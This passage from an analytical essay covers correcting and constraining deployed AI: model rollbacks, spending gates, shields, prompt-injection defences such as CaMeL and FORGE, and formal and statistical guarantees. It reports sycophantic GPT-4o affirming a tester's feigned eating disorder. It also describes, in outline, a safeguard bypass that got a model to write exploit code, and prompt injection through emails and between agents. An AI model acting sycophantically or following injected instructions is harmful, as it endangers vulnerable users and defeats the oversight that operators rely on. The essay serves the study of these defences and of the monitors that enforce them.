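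A small trial doesn't help much if nobody measures the relevant fault. People who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up, so sycophancy could even have made the results look better. A month-long trial at 1% might have led to the same decision.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and saw the problem clearly by Sunday. Late that night, about two days after the full release, it made its first correction by changing the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, and that paying users were due to follow later that day.

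The temporary fix also shows why the components matter. OpenAI added the new instructions to restrain a sycophantic model. If the company had left them in place after restoring the old model, they might have made it needlessly curt.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the measured results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and considered an early trial stage for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

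Letting testers' impressions block a launch addresses the mistake most directly, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI does this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which suggests that bad behavior can now stop a release. But that model had done worse on formal evaluations, so the decision didn't depend on a tester's impression alone.

### The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

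The following year, Anthropic had to withdraw a model completely. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with the same underlying model and stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with an order barring foreign nationals from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

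The order required Anthropic to limit who could use the system, but the company shut it down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company that cannot make a narrow correction may have to make a much broader one.

Customers felt the effects the same day. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* warned that any program with the model's name written into its code could fail until someone switched it to another model. Anthropic's other models still worked, so customers who had prepared for a switch could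 use those instead.

Access returned in stages. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the government cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders in late June, while Fable 5 remained restricted. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The notice is important because, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), users had recently criticized Anthropic for quietly downgrading some Fable 5 requests, and the company had changed the practice.

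OpenAI's rollback was easier for users because it could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within a day or so. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5 to offer, so its customers had to use a weaker model. Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before restoring access.

The security benefit of the shutdown is doubtful. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company stood to benefit from that finding, although it says government researchers also tested its safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Still, officials who hear about a way around a new model's safeguards may not know at first how much an attacker could do with it.

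Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a severity scale that could make such decisions more consistent. It would score a bypass on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. The technique in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first of these. But the scale would help in an emergency only if people could apply it within hours, and testing many other models for comparison may take longer.

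### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back a model does not undo the answers it has already given. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a tester who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the sycophantic GPT-4o for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A user who really had the illness could have received the same answer and acted on it before the rollback.

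Dangerous information is even harder to take back. O'Brien and colleagues consider containment to have failed once someone has obtained a pathogen design and shared it, but restricting the model can still prevent another incident.

A developer could sometimes reduce the remaining harm by warning the people affected, as a carmaker writes to owners about faulty brakes. To find them, it would need to search its records of past conversations. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep these records, so it could find the people affected only if those customers kept their own and agreed to search them.

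Users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that users complained almost immediately about being forced onto the new model, and that OpenAI apologized and backed down. The company restored access to an older model for unhappy users, according to The Week's *GPT-5*.

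That was a product decision, so reversing it mainly embarrassed the company. But users could put the same pressure on a company that withdrew a model for safety reasons. The pressure might be strongest when the fault is sycophancy, because the behavior that makes the model harmful also makes people like it. Giving advance notice and keeping both models available for a while would make an ordinary retirement easier, but there is no time for either in an emergency.

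### Why companies wait

A product is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that few applications depended on either, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many applications depend on. A company that withdraws a model loses revenue while it is offline, may permanently lose customers to competitors, and may have to pay damages.

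Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its released model has a serious fault. If the fault is real, another day of operation will cause $500 million of harm, of which the company will eventually pay a tenth. Shutting the model down for a day costs the company $20 million. (These figures are invented.) The shutdown would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But it would save the company only an expected $5 million, so a company that considers only its own finances will keep the model running and wait for more evidence.

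Smaller corrections change this calculation. If withdrawing one tool costs $2 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm, it saves the company an expected $4 million, so even a selfish company should withdraw the tool. This is a strong practical reason to develop narrow corrections that work quickly.

TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential bypass. More users mean more disruption from a shutdown, but also more people who could be harmed, or cause harm, if the fault is serious. A large user base is therefore a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the model available.

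Competition makes companies more inclined to delay withdrawing a faulty model, because they may lose customers to a competitor that says nothing about the same fault in its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing information about incidents and perhaps pooling the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. A club that paid part of the cost of a withdrawal would make its members more willing to act early, but it would need rules to stop careless developers from relying on the others to pay for their mistakes.

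## Rules enforced while the system runs

Runtime enforcement applies rules set in advance, so unlike a rollback, it doesn't depend on someone noticing a fault and deciding to act. A small program, called a gate or reference monitor, checks each action an untrusted system tries to take and allows only those that meet a fixed rule.

### Why the gate is easier to prove things about

A gate that enforces a spending limit may need only ten lines of code. It stores one number and makes one comparison, so a person can check every case by hand. A language model computes its output from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a precise description of which inputs lead to which actions. A proof about the model also requires an exact statement of the property to be proved, and often nobody can give one. For example, nobody can define "spend sensibly" as exactly as "spend at most $500."

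The proof about the gate assumes nothing about the model, which may propose any action, including the worst possible one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats agents the same way. The proof therefore still holds if the company replaces the model or an attacker deceives it. An attacker also can't override the gate's rules with a prompt, because the rules sit outside the text that the model reads, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out. In that paper, the gate also blocks all actions if it runs into an error itself.

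The resulting guarantee is narrow. An agent with a $500 limit can still waste $500 every day.

### A $500 spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $500 a day without approval. The gate works as follows:

1. At midnight, it sets a counter s to 0.
2. When the agent proposes a payment of c dollars, where c is not negative, the gate checks whether s + c ≤ 500.
3. If so, it adds c to s and releases the payment. If not, it blocks the payment and leaves s unchanged.

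If the agent pays $200 and then $250, the counter is at $450. The gate blocks a payment of $80, which would bring the total to $530, but allows one of $50.

A proof by induction shows that the counter never exceeds 500. Let sₙ be the counter after n proposals. At the start, s₀ = 0, which is within the limit. Now suppose that sₙ ≤ 500 and the next proposed payment is c. If the gate blocks the payment, then sₙ₊₁ = sₙ, which is at most 500. If the gate allows it, then sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + c, which is at most 500 because the gate checked this sum before allowing the payment. The limit therefore holds after any number of proposals.

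The program has to match the proof in its details. If two payments of $300 arrive together and the gate compares both with a counter of 0, it will release $600, so it must finish one check before starting the next. The agent also mustn't be able to change the date. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar daily cap on transfers as an example and takes the date from a trusted clock. Even then, the agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after, which obeys the rule as written but may not be what the company intended.

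Larger purchases need a person's approval, which has to cover one exact request. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a $700 laptop and send the money somewhere else. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which an approval applies to the complete request, including the recipient. A separate trusted program, the executor, carries out the action only after checking that the request is unchanged and that the approval is recent and unused.

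### A delayed charge and a second way to pay

The induction bounds the counter. That bound applies to real spending only if each payment the gate allows changes spending by exactly c and nothing else changes it.

Suppose the counter is at $450 and the agent rents a cloud server with a $20 setup fee. The gate allows the fee, and the counter rises to $470. The server runs for 12 hours at $15 an hour, and the provider charges another $180 to the company's card. Real spending is now $650, but the counter still shows $470 because the agent made no new proposal.

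Or suppose the agent can also use a web browser, and a shopping site has the company's card on file. With the counter at 450, the agent buys a $300 chair there. The gate controls only the payment tool, so it doesn't count the purchase, and actual spending reaches $750. In both cases the induction is still valid, but the company has exceeded its limit.

Palumbo and colleagues state the two conditions that fail here. Complete mediation means that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect, but the browser purchase never reached it. Faithful observation means that the monitor receives correct facts, but the recorded cost of the server was wrong. Their own monitor has gaps of this kind, such as not covering code that opens a raw network connection instead of using the software libraries they adapted.

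The gate can handle delayed charges by counting the maximum each commitment could cost. The server would then count as $200, and the gate would block it. An open-ended subscription has no maximum, so the gate would have to refuse it or send it to a person. The company can close the browser route by removing the stored card and giving payment details only to the executor. A $500 daily limit at the bank is a useful second safeguard because it covers both routes, although the company may still owe the cloud provider if the bank declines the charge.

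Finding every route is harder than writing the gate. Engineers also have to repeat the search whenever they give the agent a new tool.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved a general limit on monitors that follow a system step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can enforce a rule only if every violation shows in a finite record of events, so that by some step the rule has been broken and nothing later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, which covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by safety.

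The limit exists because a monitor has to decide using only the events so far. If those events could still be the start of an acceptable run, stopping the system may be a mistake, but a monitor that waits for certainty that never comes will never stop the violation. The table applies this test to some rules, several adapted from Schneider and Ray.

| Rule | Can a gate enforce it exactly? | Reason |
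|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $500 a day | Yes | The payment that passes $500 completes the violation. |
| Send no messages after reading a private file | Yes | The record shows the file being read and then the attempt to send. |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws permission | Yes | The record shows the withdrawal and then the attempt. |
| Deliver everything that customers have paid for | No | However late the delivery is, it could still come. |
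| Never keep a user waiting more than 60 seconds | No | The violation is clear after 60 seconds, but the gate can't stop the clock. |
| Let no secret influence a public message | No | The answer depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. |
| Do not mislead the customer | No | The answer depends on what the customer comes to believe. |

The 60-second rule is a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. For a monitor to enforce a rule, the rule must pass Schneider's test, and the monitor must also be able to prevent the event that completes the violation.

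When a gate can't enforce a rule exactly, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, banning an agent from sending messages after it reads a private file stops it from leaking the file in a message, but also blocks harmless messages.

"Do not mislead" is harder to replace with rules that can be checked. An agent selling used cars could truthfully write that a car has had one owner but omit that it was once in a flood. Whether this misleads the buyer depends on what the buyer already knows and will infer. The company could instead require that every offer include the inspection report and quote only prices from an approved list. A gate can check both rules, and they would prevent some deception, but an agent could follow them and still mislead people.

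The company could also have a classifier check each message. The gate would then enforce every decision the classifier makes, including the wrong ones. Ray treats a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients this way, since only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal. Such a judge has the same trade-off between missed violations and false alarms as a monitoring classifier.

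### Keeping a safe action available

The spending gate can always refuse a payment without making matters worse, but in other systems, blocking the final action may be too late to prevent harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading toward a cliff. A gate that intervenes at the edge can't prevent the fall, so it has to block earlier actions that would make the fall unavoidable.

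In this invented example, the car is 65 meters from the cliff and traveling at 20 meters per second. It can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and the gate checks one action each second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate.

| Action for the next second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed at 20 m/s | 45 m | 40 m | Allow |
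| Speed up to 22 m/s | 44 m | 48.4 m | Block |

Neither action takes the car over the cliff in that second, but after speeding up, the car could no longer stop in time.

To state the condition in general, let Next(s, a) be the set of all states that might follow if the system takes action a in state s. The gate needs a set W of acceptable states with no dead ends:

for every state s in W, there is an action a with Next(s, a) ⊆ W

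The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. The gate then applies this rule:

allow action a in state s only if Next(s, a) ⊆ W

The gate allows an action only if every state it may lead to still leaves a safe action. That safe action must meet the same condition, so the system always has a way to continue. To find the largest such set of states, W, when the number of states is finite, engineers start with all acceptable states and delete any state in which every action might lead outside the set. They repeat this until no more states need to be deleted.

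The earlier induction applies here too. If the system starts in W, every allowed action keeps it there. For the spending limit, W contains every counter value up to 500, and buying nothing is always a safe action.

Alshiekh and colleagues use such a gate, which they call a shield, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. It also works during training, when the learner might otherwise try unsafe actions to learn their effects. The effort of computing a shield doesn't depend on how complex the learner is, but the shield's guarantee depends on a rough model of the environment that includes everything the real one might do. If ice cuts the braking rate to 2 meters per second squared, the car needs 100 meters to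 stop from 20 meters per second, and a shield computed for a dry road would allow a fatal action.

### A trusted backup controller

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea by switching between two controllers. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation supervised by Lui Sha, summarizes Sha's 2001 paper on it, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers originally wanted a safe way to upgrade control systems already in operation, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. They describe three parts:

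- The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. It may contain neural networks.
- The baseline controller is a simple backup that engineers have formally verified.
- The switching logic hands control to the backup whenever the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe.

In the car example, the backup might only brake. The advanced controller can take any action as long as the car could still stop in time.

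Engineers usually have to approximate the recoverable region, and to be safe they leave out states they are unsure about. The backup then takes over more often than necessary, which reduces performance. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these unnecessary takeovers while the system runs. When a command from the advanced controller would take the system out of the known region, the backup takes over, and the software tries to prove that the backup could also have recovered from the next state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the region and doesn't intervene there next time. If it fails, the software looks for a sequence of commands that would lead back to the known region.

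They also warn that many papers on Simplex simply assume a verified backup. Without that verification, the safety guarantee is lost.

For an office agent, the usual backup is to stop and ask a person. This works well before the agent sends an email, but not after it has deleted an old database with only half the data copied to the new one. The gate should therefore check that the copy is complete before it allows the deletion. Listing such cases for office work is much harder than calculating a braking distance, so shields and Simplex probably fit agents best in narrow tasks with well-understood steps.

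### Permission systems for language-model agents

Several research groups have built gates for agents that use language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to transfer money, a rule might check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, require the agent to ask the user before continuing.

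Wang and colleagues tested a robot agent on ten categories of hazardous instructions. Without AgentSpec, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the instructions in each of nine categories and none in the tenth. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle hazards that nobody listed. When a language model wrote the rules for the robot, they caught only about 71% of the hazards.

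CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
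3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, such as a client's name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the security rules and allows or denies the call.

An attacker's text can change an extracted value or determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step. The rules in step 4 are meant to stop harmful values from reaching a tool.

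The design makes agents somewhat less useful because the privileged model has to plan before it sees the data. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents doing office work, banking and travel bookings. Unprotected agents fail some tasks too, so not all of the failures are due to CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared protected and unprotected agents on 112 professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison left out the security rules in step 4, so a full installation might complete fewer tasks.

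Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. One agent may put untrusted text into its request to another, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Performance fell by another 3.2 points on average. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without protection, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed.

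Nikolaou and colleagues add software that checks the whole plan before it runs. It can require, for example, that every path through the plan close an incident ticket or pass it on before finishing. Schneider's limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies to monitors that see only the steps taken so far. If the check fails, the privileged model gets an example of a failing path and can repair the plan. The check can confirm that the plan includes the right step, but it can't guarantee that the step will succeed.

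### Measured costs

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, seems the best-documented successor from 2026. It doesn't require a fixed plan. It records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action, then checks the action against logical rules. One rule blocks emails to outsiders that depend on sensitive data and were influenced by untrusted text.

On AgentDojo, an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks when it was repeatedly reminded of the user's request, and 14.1% of attacks on it succeeded. With FORGE checking individual actions, it completed 62.5% of the tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. A stricter set of rules, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, reduced successful attacks to 0.6% but cut completed tasks to 33.2%, a poor tradeoff for most uses. Many of the attacks that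 still counted as successful had only made the agent attempt a forbidden action, which FORGE blocked. The others involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't control in this test.

The table compares the effects on completed tasks. It includes *Bounded Agents* (2026), a permission system whose developers tested a strict version and an interactive one. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not a ranking of the systems.

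| System | Test | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Safe tasks for a robot | −4.4 |
| Bounded Agents, interactive | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8.6 |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | −9.3 |
| Bounded Agents, strict | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.9 |
| CaMeL, without its security rules | Professional tasks, average of five models | −21.6 |
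| FORGE, rules on individual actions | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | −21.2 |
| FORGE, stricter rules | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | −50.5 |
| FORGE, airline policy | Customer service, average of three models | +6.8 |

The airline result is an improvement because following the company's policy was part of the job. For example, when an agent tried to cancel a booking that wasn't eligible, FORGE blocked the attempt and returned the reason, so the agent could correct itself. The success rate rose by 31.1 points on the task-model combinations where FORGE blocked at least one action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks can raise task success by blocking actions that would silently spoil the task.

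The added running time is a smaller drawback. In the airline tests, FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to check an action. Blocked actions add more delay because the agent has to try something else. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.7 seconds with FORGE's rules on individual actions, compared with 5.9 seconds without them.

Rules that prevent a system from completing tasks can also weaken security. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field tests that overly narrow rules lead developers to turn the protections off entirely. A company may therefore get more protection from a looser rule that its developers leave on, especially if it keeps the strictest rules for irreversible actions.

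## Formal guarantees about the whole system

An engineer can prove that a gate keeps an agent within its spending limit, but that proof doesn't cover how the purchases affect people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for proofs, or at least firm bounds on risk, about an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that tests alone can't provide this. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its public release. They also point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the problem look a little easier than it is, since AI systems, unlike bridges, are given new tasks.

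### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal adds three components to the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

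One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or toxin. For each order, the system must verify that the risk stays below a set bound.

In symbols, let W be the set of world models that the engineers consider possible. The guarantee is then

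for every model w in W, P(harm | w) ≤ e

Each model can contain probabilities, such as the chance that a sensor fails. The set of models covers questions where nobody can give a probability, such as which of two theories about a virus is right, so the bound has to hold even under the worst model in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Ideally, they want society to choose the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

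They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weak versions | Middle versions | Strong versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | No explicit model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited (3) | A model that engineers have proved to be a sound simplification of physics (4), or a property that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary (5) |
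| Specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' intuitions, or written rules that an AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties (3) | Formal rules for comprehensive properties (6), or for everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Ad hoc or standardized tests | Automated searches for failures, including some that would eventually try every input (4 to 7) | A known limit on what the search has missed (8), a sound bound on the chance of failure (9), or such a bound with a proof that people can read (10) |

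Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human has read.

A high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof that a chatbot follows rules interpreted by a second AI would show only that the second AI approves of the answers. Engineers can also use different levels within one system, for example by modeling a car's sensors rigorously and its passengers more roughly.

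### How a proof can bound a probability

One way to bound the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is to assign every state of the system a score V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The chance is then at most the value of V at the start. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale.

Suppose a tank overflows at 1,000 liters. Each minute the level rises or falls by one liter with equal probability, and the process ends if the tank runs dry. Let V be the level divided by 1,000, so that V is 1 at overflow and its average change is zero. If the tank starts with one liter, the chance that it ever overflows is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. Finding a suitable V for a complicated system can be very hard, but a computer may be able to check a proposed one fairly quickly.

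The result is sensitive to the world model. If the level rises 51% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of an overflow is about 3.9%, or 39 times the proven bound.

Operators could still notice the model's error in time. At the 51% rate, an overflow typically takes about five weeks, and two weeks of readings would usually show that the level rises too often.

### Checks during operation

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring an AI system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if any appear. If switching it off would be dangerous, a trustworthy backup would take over, as in the Simplex architecture. The backup would have to meet fewer safety requirements and would rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

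They also propose to limit how long each guarantee lasts. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this probability is 99% after 10,000 steps (just under three hours) and 37% after a million steps (about 12 days). A company could therefore approve the system for three hours at a time. Renewing the approval reduces the risk only if someone compares the model with fresh evidence each time, because otherwise the small chances of error add up as before.

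Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

### Combining a proof with operational controls

A simple bound shows how much the proof and the controls each contribute. Take a fixed period, such as a year of operation. Harm can happen either while the operating assumptions hold or after one of them has failed. Let

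- e be an upper bound on the chance of harm while the assumptions hold
- d be the chance that an assumption fails
- m be the chance that, after such a failure, harm occurs before anyone stops the system.

Harm of the second kind requires both a failure and a response that comes too late, so its probability is d × m. Adding the two gives

total risk ≤ e + d × m

This assumes that stopping the system is itself safe. The table shows the bound for some invented values.

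| Situation | e | d | m | Bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, no proof | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| With a proof | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001001 |
| With a perfect proof | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| With a proof and a better response | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000501 |

In this example, the first proof reduces the bound about twentyfold. Making that proof perfect would reduce the remaining bound by only 0.1%, while halving m would nearly halve it. A company that already has a good proof should therefore usually work next on detecting and responding to failed assumptions.

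A proof with a weaker bound can also be better if it assumes less. Suppose one proof for a delivery robot gives e = 0.000001 but assumes dry floors, and the chance d that the floor is wet or another assumption fails is 0.1. A second proof allows for wet floors and gives e = 0.0001, with d = 0.01. If m is 0.1 in both cases, the overall bound is about 0.01 for the first proof and 0.0011 for the second. The second proof's overall bound is about nine times lower, although its e is 100 times higher.

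The value of m depends on how quickly a failure does harm. If harm comes at random, ten days after the failure on average, a company that needs a day to notice and stop the system has an m of about 9.5%. Cutting that time to 12 hours reduces m to about 4.9%. If harm usually comes within a minute, neither response time helps much, and the company needs an automatic backup or assumptions that fail less often.

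The least reliable number is likely to be d, because it can't be derived from a proof. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 comparable years of operation without a failed assumption to support d = 0.01 with 95% confidence. Few AI systems will have that record, so companies will mostly have to use judgment to estimate d. A company that doesn't trust the total can still use the formula to compare improvements.

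### Statistical guarantees from past cases

Where nobody can build a world model, a company may still get a guarantee from past cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses these cases to set how cautious a system should be, so that its average loss stays below a chosen level α.

Suppose a medical assistant either answers a question alone or passes it to a doctor. The loss is 1 if a wrong answer goes out without review and 0 otherwise. The company can adjust how confident the assistant must be before it answers alone. It then proceeds as follows:

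1. Collect n past questions for which the right answers are known.
2. For each confidence requirement, count the wrong answers that would have gone out.
3. Choose the least strict requirement for which (wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

The table gives invented results for 999 past questions.

| Confidence required | Questions answered alone | Wrong answers sent | (Wrong answers + 1) / 1,000 |
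|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 31 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 780 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 610 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 300 | 2 | 0.3% |

If the company wants α = 1%, it chooses the 95% requirement, and doctors handle the other 389 questions.

The extra 1 in the formula treats the next question as if the assistant will get it wrong. If the next question is as likely as any of the past ones to be a hard one, its expected loss equals the average over all 1,000, which the company has kept below 1% even in the worst case. This argument works for any model, however complicated. It also requires that extra caution never increase the loss and, as *NL2RCtrl* (2026) points out, that some available setting be cautious enough to meet the target. In this example, sending every question to a doctor would meet it.

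The promise covers only an average over all questions and over the samples the company might have collected, so the error rate can exceed the target if the company's own sample is unlucky. Errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, which is why *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average of the worst outcomes. Very low targets require a lot of data. To promise an error rate of one in a million, the company would need 999,999 past cases without an error.

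The method also requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their probabilities. Suppose that 99 of the 999 past questions were hard and produced six of the eight errors, while the 900 routine ones produced two. If hard questions later make up half of all questions, the error rate rises to about 3.1%, three times the promised limit. The calculation still gives 0.9% because it uses only the old data.

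In general, the expected loss is at most α + δ, where δ is the share of cases that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one. Here δ is about 0.4, so the bound is about 41%, which is too loose to be useful. A better option is to give more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. This works if the company knows how the mix has changed and the assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of question. It doesn't help with kinds of question that are missing from the old data.

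Agents pose an added problem because their own actions affect which situations they meet next. Many harms also have no obvious setting to adjust. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) puts the setting on the agent's choice of actions and calibrates it with data from a policy already known to be safe. This seems sensible for gradual changes to an existing system.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification is a poor fit for the physical world because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about starting conditions, which is very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers who build real systems have understood these limits for decades.

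*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the biology that some proposals require as "a thousand years of progress". The function of much human RNA, for instance, is still unknown. Engineers could more easily prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, since that requires only comparing strings of letters. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover new pathogens.

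*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is right in principle, but the estimate of that uncertainty can also be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's understanding might also be in a form that no person can audit.

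Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems the best of the three, because a written assumption can be monitored and outsiders can challenge it, though the reply doesn't show that the model will be good enough.

A second objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept this. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may work until a capable system optimizes for it. For example, a company that measures harm by counting complaints may end up with an assistant that persuades people not to complain.

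They mainly suggest specifying the behavior of the whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, but engineers can require that a self-driving car never hit one. They also think AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict. Still, most of their convincing examples are narrow, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

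People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing a range of actions a person might take and proving the system safe for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is.

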